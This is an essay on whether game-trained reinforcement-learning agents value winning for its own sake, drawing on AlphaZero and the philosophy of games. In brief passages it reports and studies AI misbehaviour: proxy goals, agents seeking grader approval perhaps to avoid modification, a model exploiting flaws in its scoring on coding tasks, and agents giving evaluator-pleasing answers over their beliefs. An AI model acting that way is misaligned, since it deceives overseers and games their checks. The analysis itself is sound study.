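# Whether training on games teaches AI agents to value winning for its own sake

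## Training on games and five accounts of what the agent learns

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, a scoring procedure scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that it more often takes actions like those that scored well. Researchers have tested the method on board games and video games for decades because games have fixed rules and clear results, and programs trained this way now play chess and Go better than any human. These programs also raise the question of whether a program trained to win comes to have winning as a goal of its own, or plays winning moves for some other reason or for none.

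*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess. It started with the rules but no other knowledge of the game, such as human games, opening theory or the values of the pieces. At first it played random moves against itself, and its only feedback was the result of each finished game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion conventional chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. AlphaZero's play tends towards winning at every move, but whether it wants to win depends partly on what counts as wanting.

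### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to another goal. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas illustrates a closely related distinction with coffee. Drinking the coffee is worthwhile in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, yet a person who wants coffee grinds beans every morning. An onlooker could not tell this person from someone who simply enjoys grinding. Handing each of them a cup of coffee that is already made would reveal the difference, because only the person who enjoys grinding would still grind beans.

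The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), explains why the test has to take this form. It holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Two people with different desires therefore act alike when they think an action serves both desires, and differently only when they think it serves just one. Mixed motives complicate the test. A father may want his child to do well both for the child's sake and because worry would keep him awake. A chess professional may love winning but also need the prize money, so taking the money away would weaken the player's effort without ending it.

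Confusing means with ends can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a simple example that an AI assistant that learns a person's preferences from her choices can produce very bad outcomes in some environments if it treats her means as her ends. A researcher who infers a program's goals from its winning moves risks making the same mistake about the program.

The theory just described ties desire to action and requires no feelings, so it can be applied to programs. If desire is instead a disposition to feel pleasure, whether AlphaZero wants to win becomes a question about consciousness. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his theory, AlphaZero comes close to wanting wins during training because of how it is built, while a frozen copy that plays just as well but no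 longer learns wants nothing. Experiments on behaviour bear most directly on the action-based sense of desire, because in that sense an agent's goal determines what it would do in situations it has not yet met.

### One round of self-play

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in chess, the position on the board) and chooses an action (a move). Its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Reward is the number the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to adjust the agent. The return is the total reward over an episode, such as a game, often with later rewards counting for less. A value estimate is a prediction of the return from a given situation if the agent follows a certain policy. For AlphaZero, capturing the opponent's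 queen usually raises the value estimate but earns no reward by itself.

Haas quotes the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, for the idea that an agent's goals can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that economists and control theorists often describe goals in a similar way, using utility functions. This is a good way to state an engineering problem. But in machine learning, Haas adds, the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, and that communication can fail. The reward used in training therefore does not settle what the finished policy is disposed to pursue.

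Self-play is training in which an agent improves by playing copies or past versions of itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination back to the earliest chess programs, where one function looked ahead and another scored the positions it reached. People wrote the scoring function in those programs by hand, whereas AlphaZero learns its own. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value estimate, which is a single number for the expected result. The search uses both to try out continuations and then produces its own move probabilities, which tend to be somewhat better than the network's. A search needs some guidance of this kind in a game like Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions and roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn, according to *A Survey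 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

A round of training begins with a game in which the search picks the moves for both sides. Suppose White gives checkmate on move 40. The program scores the final position by the rules of chess and labels every position in the game with the result, +1 where White was to move and −1 where Black was. The position where White blundered on move 12 gets the same label as the one where White made a good sacrifice on move 30. The training algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly, so that its value estimate for each position shifts towards the label and its move probabilities shift towards those of the search. The next game uses the adjusted network.

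A single label is weak evidence of a position's value, but the labels average out. If positions of a certain kind lead to a win six times in ten and to a loss the other four, the value estimate for them moves towards (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. Silver and colleagues repeated the adjustment 700,000 times on batches of 4,096 positions, which makes close to three billion position labels. AlphaGo Zero, a version of the method for Go alone, trained by self-play for three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

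During training, AlphaZero's network receives the board as input but never the reward, which affects the network by changing its parameters. The value estimate, the part of AlphaZero that looks most like a goal, predicts both the result of the game and the reward, because in this training they are the same number. Nobody can tell from that number alone which of the two, if either, the program is pursuing.

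### Five accounts of the trained agent

On the winning view, the trained agent has winning as a terminal goal. It is disposed to make whatever moves it predicts will win, including odd ones in positions unlike any it has seen, and it would keep doing so even if winning led to nothing further.

On the proxy view, the agent pursues something that went along with winning in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When coins were later placed elsewhere, the agent ran past them to the right-hand end. They expect agents to pick up proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often, and they compare this to evolution, which selected humans for offspring but produced creatures who care more about food and love. In chess, taking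 pieces could become such a proxy, because captures happen many times a game and a win at most once. But a strong player that followed so crude a proxy would lose games, because good play sometimes requires giving pieces away, so any proxy that survives in a champion has to match winning closely. Early training may still leave traces. Brown (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and found that goals learnt early can persist and influence later ones.

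The reward view is that the agent pursues reward itself, or the approval of its grader, meaning whatever scores its output in training or testing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, count an agent as seeking reward only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, so collecting a lot of reward is not enough. A reward-seeking agent may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. By this standard the reward view fits AlphaZero poorly, since its input contains nothing about graders. The view could plausibly fit language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how people train language models.

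The temporary-end view comes from the philosophy of games, where C. Thi Nguyen describes people who adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle and drop it when the game is over. Applied to a trained agent, it is the hypothesis that the agent pursues winning only while a situation calls for it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites a similar pattern in a model studied at the AI company Anthropic, which exploited flaws in its scoring when it wrote code but behaved as intended in ordinary chat. That switching did not involve games, so it gives the view only limited plausibility.

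On the no-goal view, the agent has effective habits of play but no goals. Langosco and colleagues formalize this idea by distinguishing agents, whose behaviour some reward function explains, from devices, which merely run a policy. They compare two probabilities for observed behaviour τ. The first, p<sub>agt</sub>(τ), is averaged over possible reward functions that an agent might be optimizing, and the second, p<sub>dev</sub>(τ), is averaged over possible unoptimized policies. Behaviour in a new environment counts as goal-directed if p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is larger on average. The result depends on which reward functions and policies one thinks likely beforehand, and for some natural choices the calculation is intractable.

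Haas's example of goal-directed decision, as opposed to habit, is a chess player thinking through a tree of possible moves, and AlphaZero's search works in a very similar way. The no-goal view is therefore more plausible for the network alone than for the network and search together. *The behavioral selection model* gives a more general reason to doubt this view, which is that habits fail in situations they don't cover, so varied training should favour broader motives. But it also allows that a collection of narrow patterns may be enough when training offers few kinds of incentive, and self-play at chess offers only one.

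The accounts make these predictions:

| Account | Ordinary training game | Game where winning earns nothing | Game that can be won by breaking its rules | Task outside any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning view | Strong play | Plays to win as before | Cheats if the goal is the recorded result; keeps to the rules if only a legal win will do | Treats the task as a contest, or looks for one |
| Proxy view | Strong play | Pursues the proxy as before | Cheats only if cheating yields more of the proxy | Pursues the proxy wherever something like it turns up |
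| Reward view | Strong play | Stops trying to win and does whatever does earn reward | Cheats if it expects the grader to credit the result | Does what it believes the grader of that task rewards |
| Temporary-end view | Strong play | Plays to win while the situation still calls for it | Keeps to the rules if it took up winning as part of playing; otherwise the view leaves this open | Drops the aim of winning and does the task |
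| No-goal view | Strong play | Makes the same moves from habit | Makes its usual moves and passes over the unfamiliar illegal one | Repeats bits of its play where the task resembles the game |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour in the ordinary training game, so no number of training games, however well played, can be evidence for one account over another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that, in AI generally, very different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and radically different behaviour afterwards. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a related theorem about honesty. If a training method does not favour any one of several equally capable agents, it may produce one that gives the answers its evaluators would accept instead of the answers it believes, even when all the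 feedback in training is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and training algorithms have biases, for example towards simple rules, that can make one account likelier than another before anyone runs a test.

The column where winning earns nothing resembles a test used in animal research. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes it as the standard test for habit in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets repellent by pairing them with a toxin, then watches whether the rat still presses when no pellets arrive. If the rat slows down, it was pressing for the food, and if it carries on, it was pressing from habit. Practice alone did not determine whether rats formed habits. Rats still pressed for the food after about 1,054 rewarded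 presses when a signal brought food only half the time, while rats for which the signal always brought food formed habits. AlphaZero's millions of games are therefore weak evidence by themselves that its play is habit.

The result is harder to interpret with a game-playing agent. If the agent keeps playing after winning stops earning reward, the cause could be habit or a terminal goal of winning, which the loss of reward would not affect. To tell these apart, an experimenter must change what counts as a win so that the familiar moves now lose, and the agent must be able to detect the change. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that goal-directed action is mistaken for habit when an experimenter fails to make the outcome worthless. Similarly, a program that cannot learn that wins no longer count will keep playing whatever its goals are.

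AlphaZero is a poor subject for most of these tests. Its only input is the board, so nobody can tell it that a win has become worthless. Its search considers only legal moves, so it cannot cheat. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy cannot be given any other task. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to use agents whose surroundings they can rearrange, such as small programs in mazes, or language models, which can be given almost any task described in words.

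## What philosophers mean by playing to win

The winning view and the temporary-end view both draw on philosophers' descriptions of human players. Philosophers still disagree about whether a cheat can win and whether anyone can want to win only temporarily. Most of them start from the work of Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that no single feature is common to all games. Suits thought he could define playing a game, and according to an essay in the New Statesman (2019), he showed that Wittgenstein gave up too quickly.

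### Suits's definition

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) rejects the idea that playing a game means deliberately choosing inefficient means. Golf seems to fit that idea, because someone who only wanted a ball in a hole would carry it there and drop it in, while a golfer starts several hundred yards away and hits it with a club. But the golfer wants to get the ball into the hole in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing with a club, so a club is the only means to that end. Players who try hard are as careful about means and ends as anyone at work.

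Separating the player's goals resolves the puzzle. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), Suits imagines asking a long-distance runner why she has entered a race. She could truthfully say that she wants to cross the line ahead of the others, to win, or to take part. These goals are different, because a runner who cuts across the infield may cross the line first without winning, and one who finishes last has still taken part. A golfer likewise wants to get the ball in the hole, to win, and to play golf. Using a club is a poor way to get a ball into a hole, but the golfer can't win at golf without one.

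One of the definition's four elements is the prelusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game), which is the state of affairs that a game aims at, described without its rules. In golf it is a ball in a hole, no matter how the ball got there. Chess fits less neatly. Suits describes its goal as a position in which the opponent's king cannot move "in terms of the rules of chess", so even the goal depends partly on the rules.

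The permitted means, or lusory means, are the ways the rules allow a player to reach the prelusory goal. A golfer may strike the ball with a club but may not throw it. In Suits's boxing example, the prelusory goal is for an opponent to stay down for a count of ten. Shooting him through the head would achieve that goal but would not win the match.

Constitutive rules, in Suits's sense, forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. Golf's rules forbid carrying the ball to the hole, and they would have to forbid a homing device that guaranteed a hole in one. There is no game if the rules forbid nothing, and nobody can play if they forbid too much, as when runners must stay on a track that never reaches the finish line. "Keep your eye on the ball" is a rule of skill, so a golfer who ignores it is still playing golf, though badly. Some rules also carry a fixed penalty, and a hockey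 player may sensibly break one to gain an advantage.

The lusory attitude means accepting constitutive rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. Restrictions alone do not make a game. For example, a politician who wants to win an election without lying also gives up an effective means, but has other reasons to be honest. Suits illustrates the difference with a labyrinth that has paper walls. One person wants to be outside and would rather not damage the walls, and so accepts a lift when a friend appears overhead in a helicopter. Another wants to get out by finding the way through, and so declines the lift.

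*The Elements of Sport* illustrates the same contrast with a conversation. Smith wants to go from A to C to hear a concert, and the quickest way is through B. When he learns of a rule against going through B, he starts a petition to revoke it. Jones is also going from A to C but refuses to sign. He has no particular interest in being at C. He is in a race and wants to get there before Robinson without going through B, so following the rule is part of his goal.

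For Suits, to play a game is to try to reach a goal under rules that forbid better ways of reaching it, and to accept those rules for the sake of the activity. His short version is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The lusory attitude explains why a player accepts the rules, but not why they play or how much the game matters to them. Someone hoping for a cash prize can have the attitude, and so can someone obsessed with the game. Suits imagines George, who is so devoted to golf that his wife and six children have become destitute. George's wife complains that golf has stopped being a game for him and become a way of life. Suits answers that golf is still a game even though it has taken over George's life, and that her outrage has a lot to do with its being a game. A person can care about a game above everything else and still be playing it.

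### Triflers, cheats and spoilsports

Suits's best-known book, *The Grasshopper* (1978), is a dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper defends a life of play. It also describes three characters who resemble players but are not quite players. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes the passage that distinguishes them by whether they recognize the game's rules, its goal and its institution. The institution is everything around the rules and the goal, such as the track, the other players and the spectators.

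| | Rules | Goal | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Trifler | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Cheat | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Spoilsport | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

A trifler at chess might make only legal moves while trying to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern. A cheat wants checkmate and moves a knight along a diagonal when the opponent looks away. A spoilsport knocks the board over. The cheat needs the institution of chess, because cheating works only while the opponent keeps playing and someone is there to award the prize.

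Cheating also needs some rules to remain in force. *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from Suits's book, tells of two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. This works well for a while. They play golf with radar-controlled balls, and Abdul hires two men to raise and lower the tennis net to his advantage. Then they play chess. Ivan moves his queen illegally to give check, and Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Ivan rearranges the pieces into a checkmate and announces that he has won. Abdul throws every piece but his own king on the floor and says that the king can still move. They end up fighting all night. Checkmate means that a king has no legal escape, so neither man can achieve it once both ignore the rules.

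### Whether a cheat can win

Ivan clearly hasn't won, but he and his opponent both broke the rules openly. A cheat whom nobody catches is a more interesting case. The argument that even this cheat cannot win depends on the idea that some rules create the activity they govern.

John Rawls set out the idea in 1955 by contrasting two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, a rule records what has usually turned out best, and a person may set it aside when following it would be wrong in a particular case. On the practice conception, rules define a practice, and some actions exist only inside it. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but stealing a base or striking out is possible only in baseball. In Rawls's example, if a batter asked for four strikes instead of three because that would be best on the whole this time, it would be kindest to assume he was joking.

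John Searle drew a similar contrast in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern behaviour that exists without them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules create new forms of behaviour, and Searle gives their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". In chess, for instance, a certain arrangement of pieces counts as checkmate. In his later article *Constitutive Rules*, he distinguishes brute facts, which need no institution, from institutional facts, which exist only within systems of constitutive rules. A ball lying in a hole is a brute fact, while somebody winning at golf is an institutional fact.

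Suits argues that a cheat cannot win a game, because nobody can really win a game without playing it, and nobody can really play it without obeying its rules. A golfer who lies about her score may take home the trophy, but on this view she has not won the tournament. According to Suits, a poker player who cheats to get the pot has replaced the goal of winning with the goal of gaining money.

In 1981, Craig Lehman objected to Suits's argument with the case of Gaylord Perry, a baseball pitcher whom many fans believed to be throwing illegal spitballs. If the fans were right, the argument seems to imply that Perry never won a game of baseball, or even competed in one, and Lehman thought nobody could seriously believe this. He concluded that players can break some rules, but not too many, and still be playing. Searle made a similar claim in 2010, writing that playing chess requires acting in accordance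 with a sufficient number of its rules.

MacRae (2024), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, agrees with Lehman about Perry but for a different reason. MacRae considers what happens to the forbidden act rather than how many rules were broken, since a bank robber is still a robber even if most of what he did in the bank was legal. The rules of chess specify every permissible move, and an illegal move is void, just as an invalid will transfers no property. In team sports such as hockey, many forbidden acts are fouls, and the rules set penalties for them. A foul is therefore part of the game, although no player ought to commit one, and a player who fouls undetected can go on to win. MacRae concludes that cheats do sometimes literally win at sports. The saying that cheats never win is true only as a refusal to honour them, much as someone might deny that a coward is a real man.

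Wolf-Root (2019), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends a narrower version of Suits's claim that cheaters are not playing. Suits defined playing a game rather than games themselves, so his definition only implies that people are not playing while they break a constitutive rule. A golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre with her foot stops playing golf for that moment, but she may have been playing just before and after. Doping is a harder case, because a sprinter with a banned drug in his blood breaks the rules for the whole race. Wolf-Root deals with such cases by treating the race as a game nested inside a larger one.

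Another hard case comes from Michael Ridge. A tournament chess player opens with two illegal moves. Under the international federation's rules at the time, the player loses the game and drops in the ratings, which seems odd if making illegal moves means the player never played. Wolf-Root replies that a rating system has to record something for every scheduled game. Similarly, a sprinter who misses a semi-final fails to qualify for the final, like those who ran and lost, but nobody would say the absent sprinter raced.

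MacRae and Wolf-Root disagree about what should be called winning, but both distinguish the result officials record from the result a player earns under the rules. A player who wants the recorded result has a reason to cheat whenever cheating would go unnoticed, unlike a player who wants the earned result.

### Achievement play and striving play

Suits's definition does not explain why people play, a question C. Thi Nguyen takes up. He accepts the definition for games in which people struggle towards a goal, but thinks it leaves out some games of make-believe, which have no obstacles. In *Games*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes the goal of a game, which a player aims at while playing, from the player's purpose in playing it. When friends play charades, each player's goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun. A player who competes so aggressively that everyone else is miserable may win but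 fail completely in the purpose.

In achievement play, a person plays for the sake of winning or of something that winning brings. In striving play, a person adopts the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) describes striving play as an inversion of ordinary life, because striving players choose an end for the sake of the means of pursuing it, whereas people ordinarily choose means for the sake of their ends. Some striving players do this for the aesthetic pleasure of acting well, as when a chess player finds an elegant way out of a trap and feels that her abilities exactly match what the position demands.

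Achievement play covers two different motives. Nguyen's examples include people who simply want to win, for whom winning is a terminal goal, and poker professionals who play for money, for whom it is an instrumental goal. Even good evidence that someone is an achievement player therefore does not show that they value winning for its own sake. Striving play divides in the same way. One runner may love the struggle of a marathon, while another may run marathons for her health. The same person can also engage in achievement play and striving play at once.

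One of his arguments that striving play exists concerns racquetball, which he took up with his wife for health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched and having exciting games, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should certainly accept, because lessons would bring more wins. But he could quite reasonably refuse, because the games would become lopsided and dull. He tries wholeheartedly to win each game, but his choices between games show no interest in winning more of them.

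A second argument relies on what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if the players try to win, even though the most fun part is failing. In one, everybody puts a paper grocery bag over their head and stumbles around the room trying to pull the bags off the others. Anyone who loses their bag is out, and the last person still wearing one wins. The best part is watching how long the winner takes to notice that nobody else is left. Twister is similar, since the funniest moment is when everyone falls over.

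People sensibly choose games whose best moment is a failure. Nobody with a lasting interest in winning would pick a game for the pleasure of failing at it, so some people must try to win without having that interest, which is striving play. A particular player may want to win and take the laughter as a consolation, but that does not explain why whole groups seek out these games. The argument proves that striving play is possible, but not that it is common.

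The striving player's aim of winning is an example of what Nguyen calls a disposable end. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, describes a disposable end as a genuine aim that, while it lasts, the person does not pursue merely as a means. The person adopts it voluntarily and for a limited time, and can give it up "without doing significant damage to one's enduring value system".

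Nguyen argues that winning is not just a means to having fun, because some purposes defeat themselves when people pursue them directly. Someone who plays chess to relax will not relax if she keeps checking whether she is relaxed yet. She has to stop thinking about that purpose and care about the game. If a friend asks during the game why she took a bishop, she will answer that she wants to win, and at that moment she has no further reason in mind. Her reason for wanting to win at all lies outside the game. Winning thus functions as a terminal goal during play and as a means in her life as a whole. To explain how one person can manage both, Nguyen describes a layered agent, in which an inner agent cares only about winning while the enduring person stays in the background and monitors how things are going.

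### Whether players can seal off the aim of winning

Camp doubts that people keep the two layers so far apart. She begins with a rival explanation, that striving players only pretend to want to win. On this view, a theatregoer whose heart races during a frightening scene isn't really afraid, because they don't believe they are in danger and don't run for the exit. A striving player's sweat and adrenaline likewise wouldn't amount to a real desire to win, because the player does nothing outside the game to support it. Camp points out that Nguyen and the defender of pretence agree about the player's moves and feelings, and agree that the player has no lasting wish to win. They disagree only about how to describe the player's state of mind during the game, and both assume that the game is separate from the rest of the player's life.

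Camp rejects this separation. In her experience, even skilled and engaged players stay aware of the people around the table, and their hopes and fears about those people affect which moves look attractive. She hates Monopoly partly because her ability to revel in ruining others on the board shows something about her real character. Brenda Romero's board game *Train* relies on the same connection. Players move yellow pieces across a board as efficiently as they can, then feel complicit when they realize that, in the game's story, they have been shipping prisoners to concentration camps. Camp adds that when players do become completely absorbed, they may have temporarily slipped into achievement play. Her evidence is examples and personal observation, but the examples are familiar enough that Nguyen needs to account for them.

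Nguyen's direct reply, *Games Unlike Life* (2023), describes her position as the view that games are not particularly special, because people's agency is fluid throughout ordinary life. He had already answered much the same worry about leaks between game and life in *The opacity of play* (2021), a response to several commentators. One of them, the philosopher Adrian Currie, imagined a party where people are playing a game with paper bags. A rich guest who hates silliness offers a collection of Fabergé eggs to the winner of the next round. Everybody starts to play in earnest, and the game stops being fun. If the players had already been devoted to winning, the prize should have made no difference.

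Nguyen grants that much casual play is like this. He says he only claimed that complete absorption is possible and sometimes happens. The clearest cases, he says, are tournament players who compete for love of the struggle. A prize would not change how they play, because they are already trying as hard as they can. He also introduces what he calls the flickering agent. At a board game night, he may be absorbed in winning until he notices that another player's position has collapsed and they are having a bad time. He steps back, decides not to exploit the weakness, and then returns to playing hard with that restriction.

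The reply leaves striving play possible but makes the purest cases hard to observe. Nguyen accepts that a fully absorbed striving player and an achievement player behave identically during a game, so an observer has to look at what they do outside it. Stephanie Patridge, one of his commentators, gives the example of a professional athlete who may quit while still winning because the sport is no longer enjoyable, which someone who cared only about winning would have no reason to do.

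### How a means becomes an end

People can also fail to drop an aim they meant to hold only temporarily. Camp warns that games train habits of attention, so a kind person who plays Monopoly only to placate a whining child may afterward be quicker to notice chances to exploit other people's money troubles. John Stuart Mill described a more general process in *Utilitarianism* (1861).

Mill's main example is money. He says it is no more desirable in itself than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people first want it only for what it will buy. But because money helps satisfy so many desires, they come to associate it with satisfaction in general, and some end up wanting to have it more than to spend it. His evidence is that the desire for money can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys fade.

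Mill applied this account to power and fame as well, and it extends easily to winning. A girl might start entering chess tournaments to please her father and still badly want to win them years after his death. Mill did not think such changes were generally mistakes. His larger aim was to explain how people can come to love virtue for its own sake, as part of their happiness, which he thought was a very good thing.

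Nguyen is more worried. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers them a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Value capture occurs when the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, a person buys a Fitbit to become healthier and ends up chasing step counts. His 2020 book *Games* already warned about such devices and about employers who rank co-workers publicly to make them compete, according to a review in *The Philosophers' Magazine*. Another of his examples comes from research on American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Applicants once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, but after a magazine began to rank the schools, many just aimed for the highest-ranked one that would admit them.

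Mill's miser came to desire money through his own experience of what it can do, whereas the Fitbit owner adopted a measure that a company designed for a mass market, and it may fit her health badly. She may not have noticed that the measure replaced her original goal, since she can still tell herself that she is walking for her health. A person can also pursue a number without being captured by it. A scientist who pursues citations only because her job depends on them still has her own values, and she would stop counting citations if her job became secure.

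In his most recent book, *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores bring so much pleasure in games and so often spoil work and education. A game's score is at least as crude as a citation count, but the players chose the game, they can play a different one tomorrow, and usually nothing else depends on the result. In institutions, other people tie salaries, promotions and admissions to scores, so the people being scored can rarely stop pursuing them.

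### Five questions to ask of any player

A player's moves seldom show which of these motives the player has. Five questions help to separate the motives, and they can be asked about any player, though whether a program can play a game in Suits's sense is a separate issue.

1. Does the player represent the win as its aim? A child who has memorized a short sequence of chess moves may give checkmate without knowing what checkmate is. A trifler knows perfectly well what it is and aims at something else.

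2. Does the player want the win when nothing follows from it? Someone who simply wants to win does, and the poker professional does not. An absorbed striving player would also say yes in the middle of a game, so the question has to cover choices made between games, such as whether to take free lessons.

3. Does a win by forbidden means count for the player? Watching for cheating is not enough to answer this, because fear of punishment keeps some people honest who would be delighted with a stolen trophy. What matters is whether a player who got away with cheating would regard the aim as achieved.

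4. Can the player drop the aim afterwards? Most people at a party have forgotten the score by the time they leave, while a person whose values a score has captured keeps counting. A yes is not proof of striving play, since a poker professional may also stop caring about the cards as soon as the money is safe.

5. Would the player accept a harder path for the sake of playing? Everyone who plays in Suits's sense accepts some unnecessary obstacles, because the rules impose them. Striving players may go further and take on a handicap to keep a game close. Some achievement players would do so too, because they value a win more when it was hard to get, and the way to tell them apart is to see how they feel about a close game that they lost.

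## Whether a trained program can play a game at all

People commonly say that computers play chess, and computers win more often than any human. But some writers think that a program such as AlphaZero makes chess moves without playing chess, much as dice are used in Monopoly but do not play it. If they are right, accounts of why people play may not apply to the program, though it would not follow that the program cannot want to win.

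### Strategies, dealers and casinos

The game designer Frank Lantz argues that Bowser, the monster in Super Mario Bros, isn't playing the game but is one of the things the player has to deal with. In StarCraft 2, the player fights an enemy commander called Mengsk in the story mode and a computer opponent in another mode. Most people would say that the computer opponent is playing StarCraft and Mengsk isn't. Lantz asks them to imagine that the same code controls both. The player would then face the same enemy in each mode, and only the menu would differ.

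Lantz's main example is a card printed with the best move for every hand in blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is a strategy, which is something a player uses. The dealer isn't playing either. She holds cards and takes turns, but the rules fix everything she does, and if she forgot to stop at 17, the players could halt the game, just as tennis players could if the wind blew down the net. Lantz thinks the casino is playing, because it chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes, notices the results and can quit.

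A blackjack strategy card lists different moves for a dealer's 6 and a dealer's 7, but nothing on it distinguishes blackjack from gin rummy. Lantz considers AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, the same kind of thing, a very complex strategy with no concept of winning or losing. He points out that even weak players can repeatedly beat KataGo, a similar program, with one trick. In Lantz's view, KataGo's developers are playing when they notice the losses, care about them and change the program.

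A friend objected that Lantz might as well deny that airplanes fly, since they don't flap their wings, and that there is only one way to measure how brilliant a chess player is. Lantz replied that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, says classical chess bores him. A program cannot get bored with chess, because it has nothing to compare chess with. The friend is right about skill, but a program with a brilliant strategy might still not be playing a game.

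The argument is strongest against programs that know a single game. A language model can tell blackjack from gin rummy, explain what counts as winning at each and suggest a different game. Lantz himself thinks engineers could solve the problem, and his standard for playing a game is not very high, since he counts dogs playing fetch and small children who barely know the rules as players.

### Commitment to the rules

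The philosopher John Haugeland thought that playing a game requires much more. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of his book *Having Thought*, explains that he distinguished two kinds of skill. Mundane skills let a chess player recognize the pieces, move them and see that a king is in check. Constitutive skills let her tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make it chess. She must also be committed to those standards, so if a rook has somehow moved diagonally, she finds out what went wrong and fixes it, or else gives up the game.

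A chess program has most of the mundane skills, and the software around it may reject an opponent's illegal move, but the program does not insist on anything. If someone gave AlphaZero's network a position with nine white pawns, which no legal game can produce, the network would return move probabilities and a value estimate as usual. Haugeland's best-known complaint about artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this complaint to language models, arguing that nothing can understand language unless it cares about the world and can take responsibility.

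In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss what it means for a computer to follow a rule. Haugeland says that even the moon follows a rule, if following a rule only means moving as the rule describes. He finds computers and people more interesting because they can take in and act on many different rules. But a person can refuse to follow a rule, he says, while a computer cannot refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Perhaps a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule. Haugeland calls that suggestion absurd and "even vile", which expresses his conviction but doesn't refute the suggestion.

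His contrast also mixes up two sets of rules. A computer must follow the instructions in its program, but those instructions are not the rules of chess. A computer running a language model follows its program every time, and the text it produces may still contain an illegal chess move. Similarly, a chess player can cheat even though her brain cells always follow the laws of chemistry.

The point about commitment survives this objection because it concerns what a player does when something goes wrong on the board. But the standard is demanding. A five-year-old who doesn't notice that a rook has moved diagonally fails to meet it, yet Lantz regards such a child as almost the ideal player. Not everyone influenced by Haugeland thinks that machines must always fall short, either. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) drawing on his work suggests that people might eventually make computers give a damn.

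### Resistance and experience

Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, goes further and denies that computers do anything, including compute. He argues that people use them to play and compute, just as people use pencils to write. In his view, the computing pioneer Alan Turing left a misleading picture of games as tidy worlds with fixed rules and clear scores. Games also test the people who play them. A child at a chess tournament may feel sick with nerves, and Noë thinks this possibility is essential to human games. People also resist the constraints of what they do. A piano limits which notes are available and how the hands can move, and pianists make music partly by struggling against those limits. People likewise argue about words while they talk. Noë holds that machines have no concerns of their own and only make moves in "spaces opened up by our concerns".

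Noë describes human activity well, but it isn't clear how much of what he describes is necessary for playing. Someone who feels calm before every game and has never questioned a rule of chess is still playing chess. His claim that computers don't compute is also hard to accept. As *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* observes, most people deny that calculators think but readily say that they add and multiply. Noë needs a reason to treat playing differently from adding. Suits's definition may supply one, because it makes playing a game depend on why the player accepts the rules, while adding doesn't depend on the reason for doing it.

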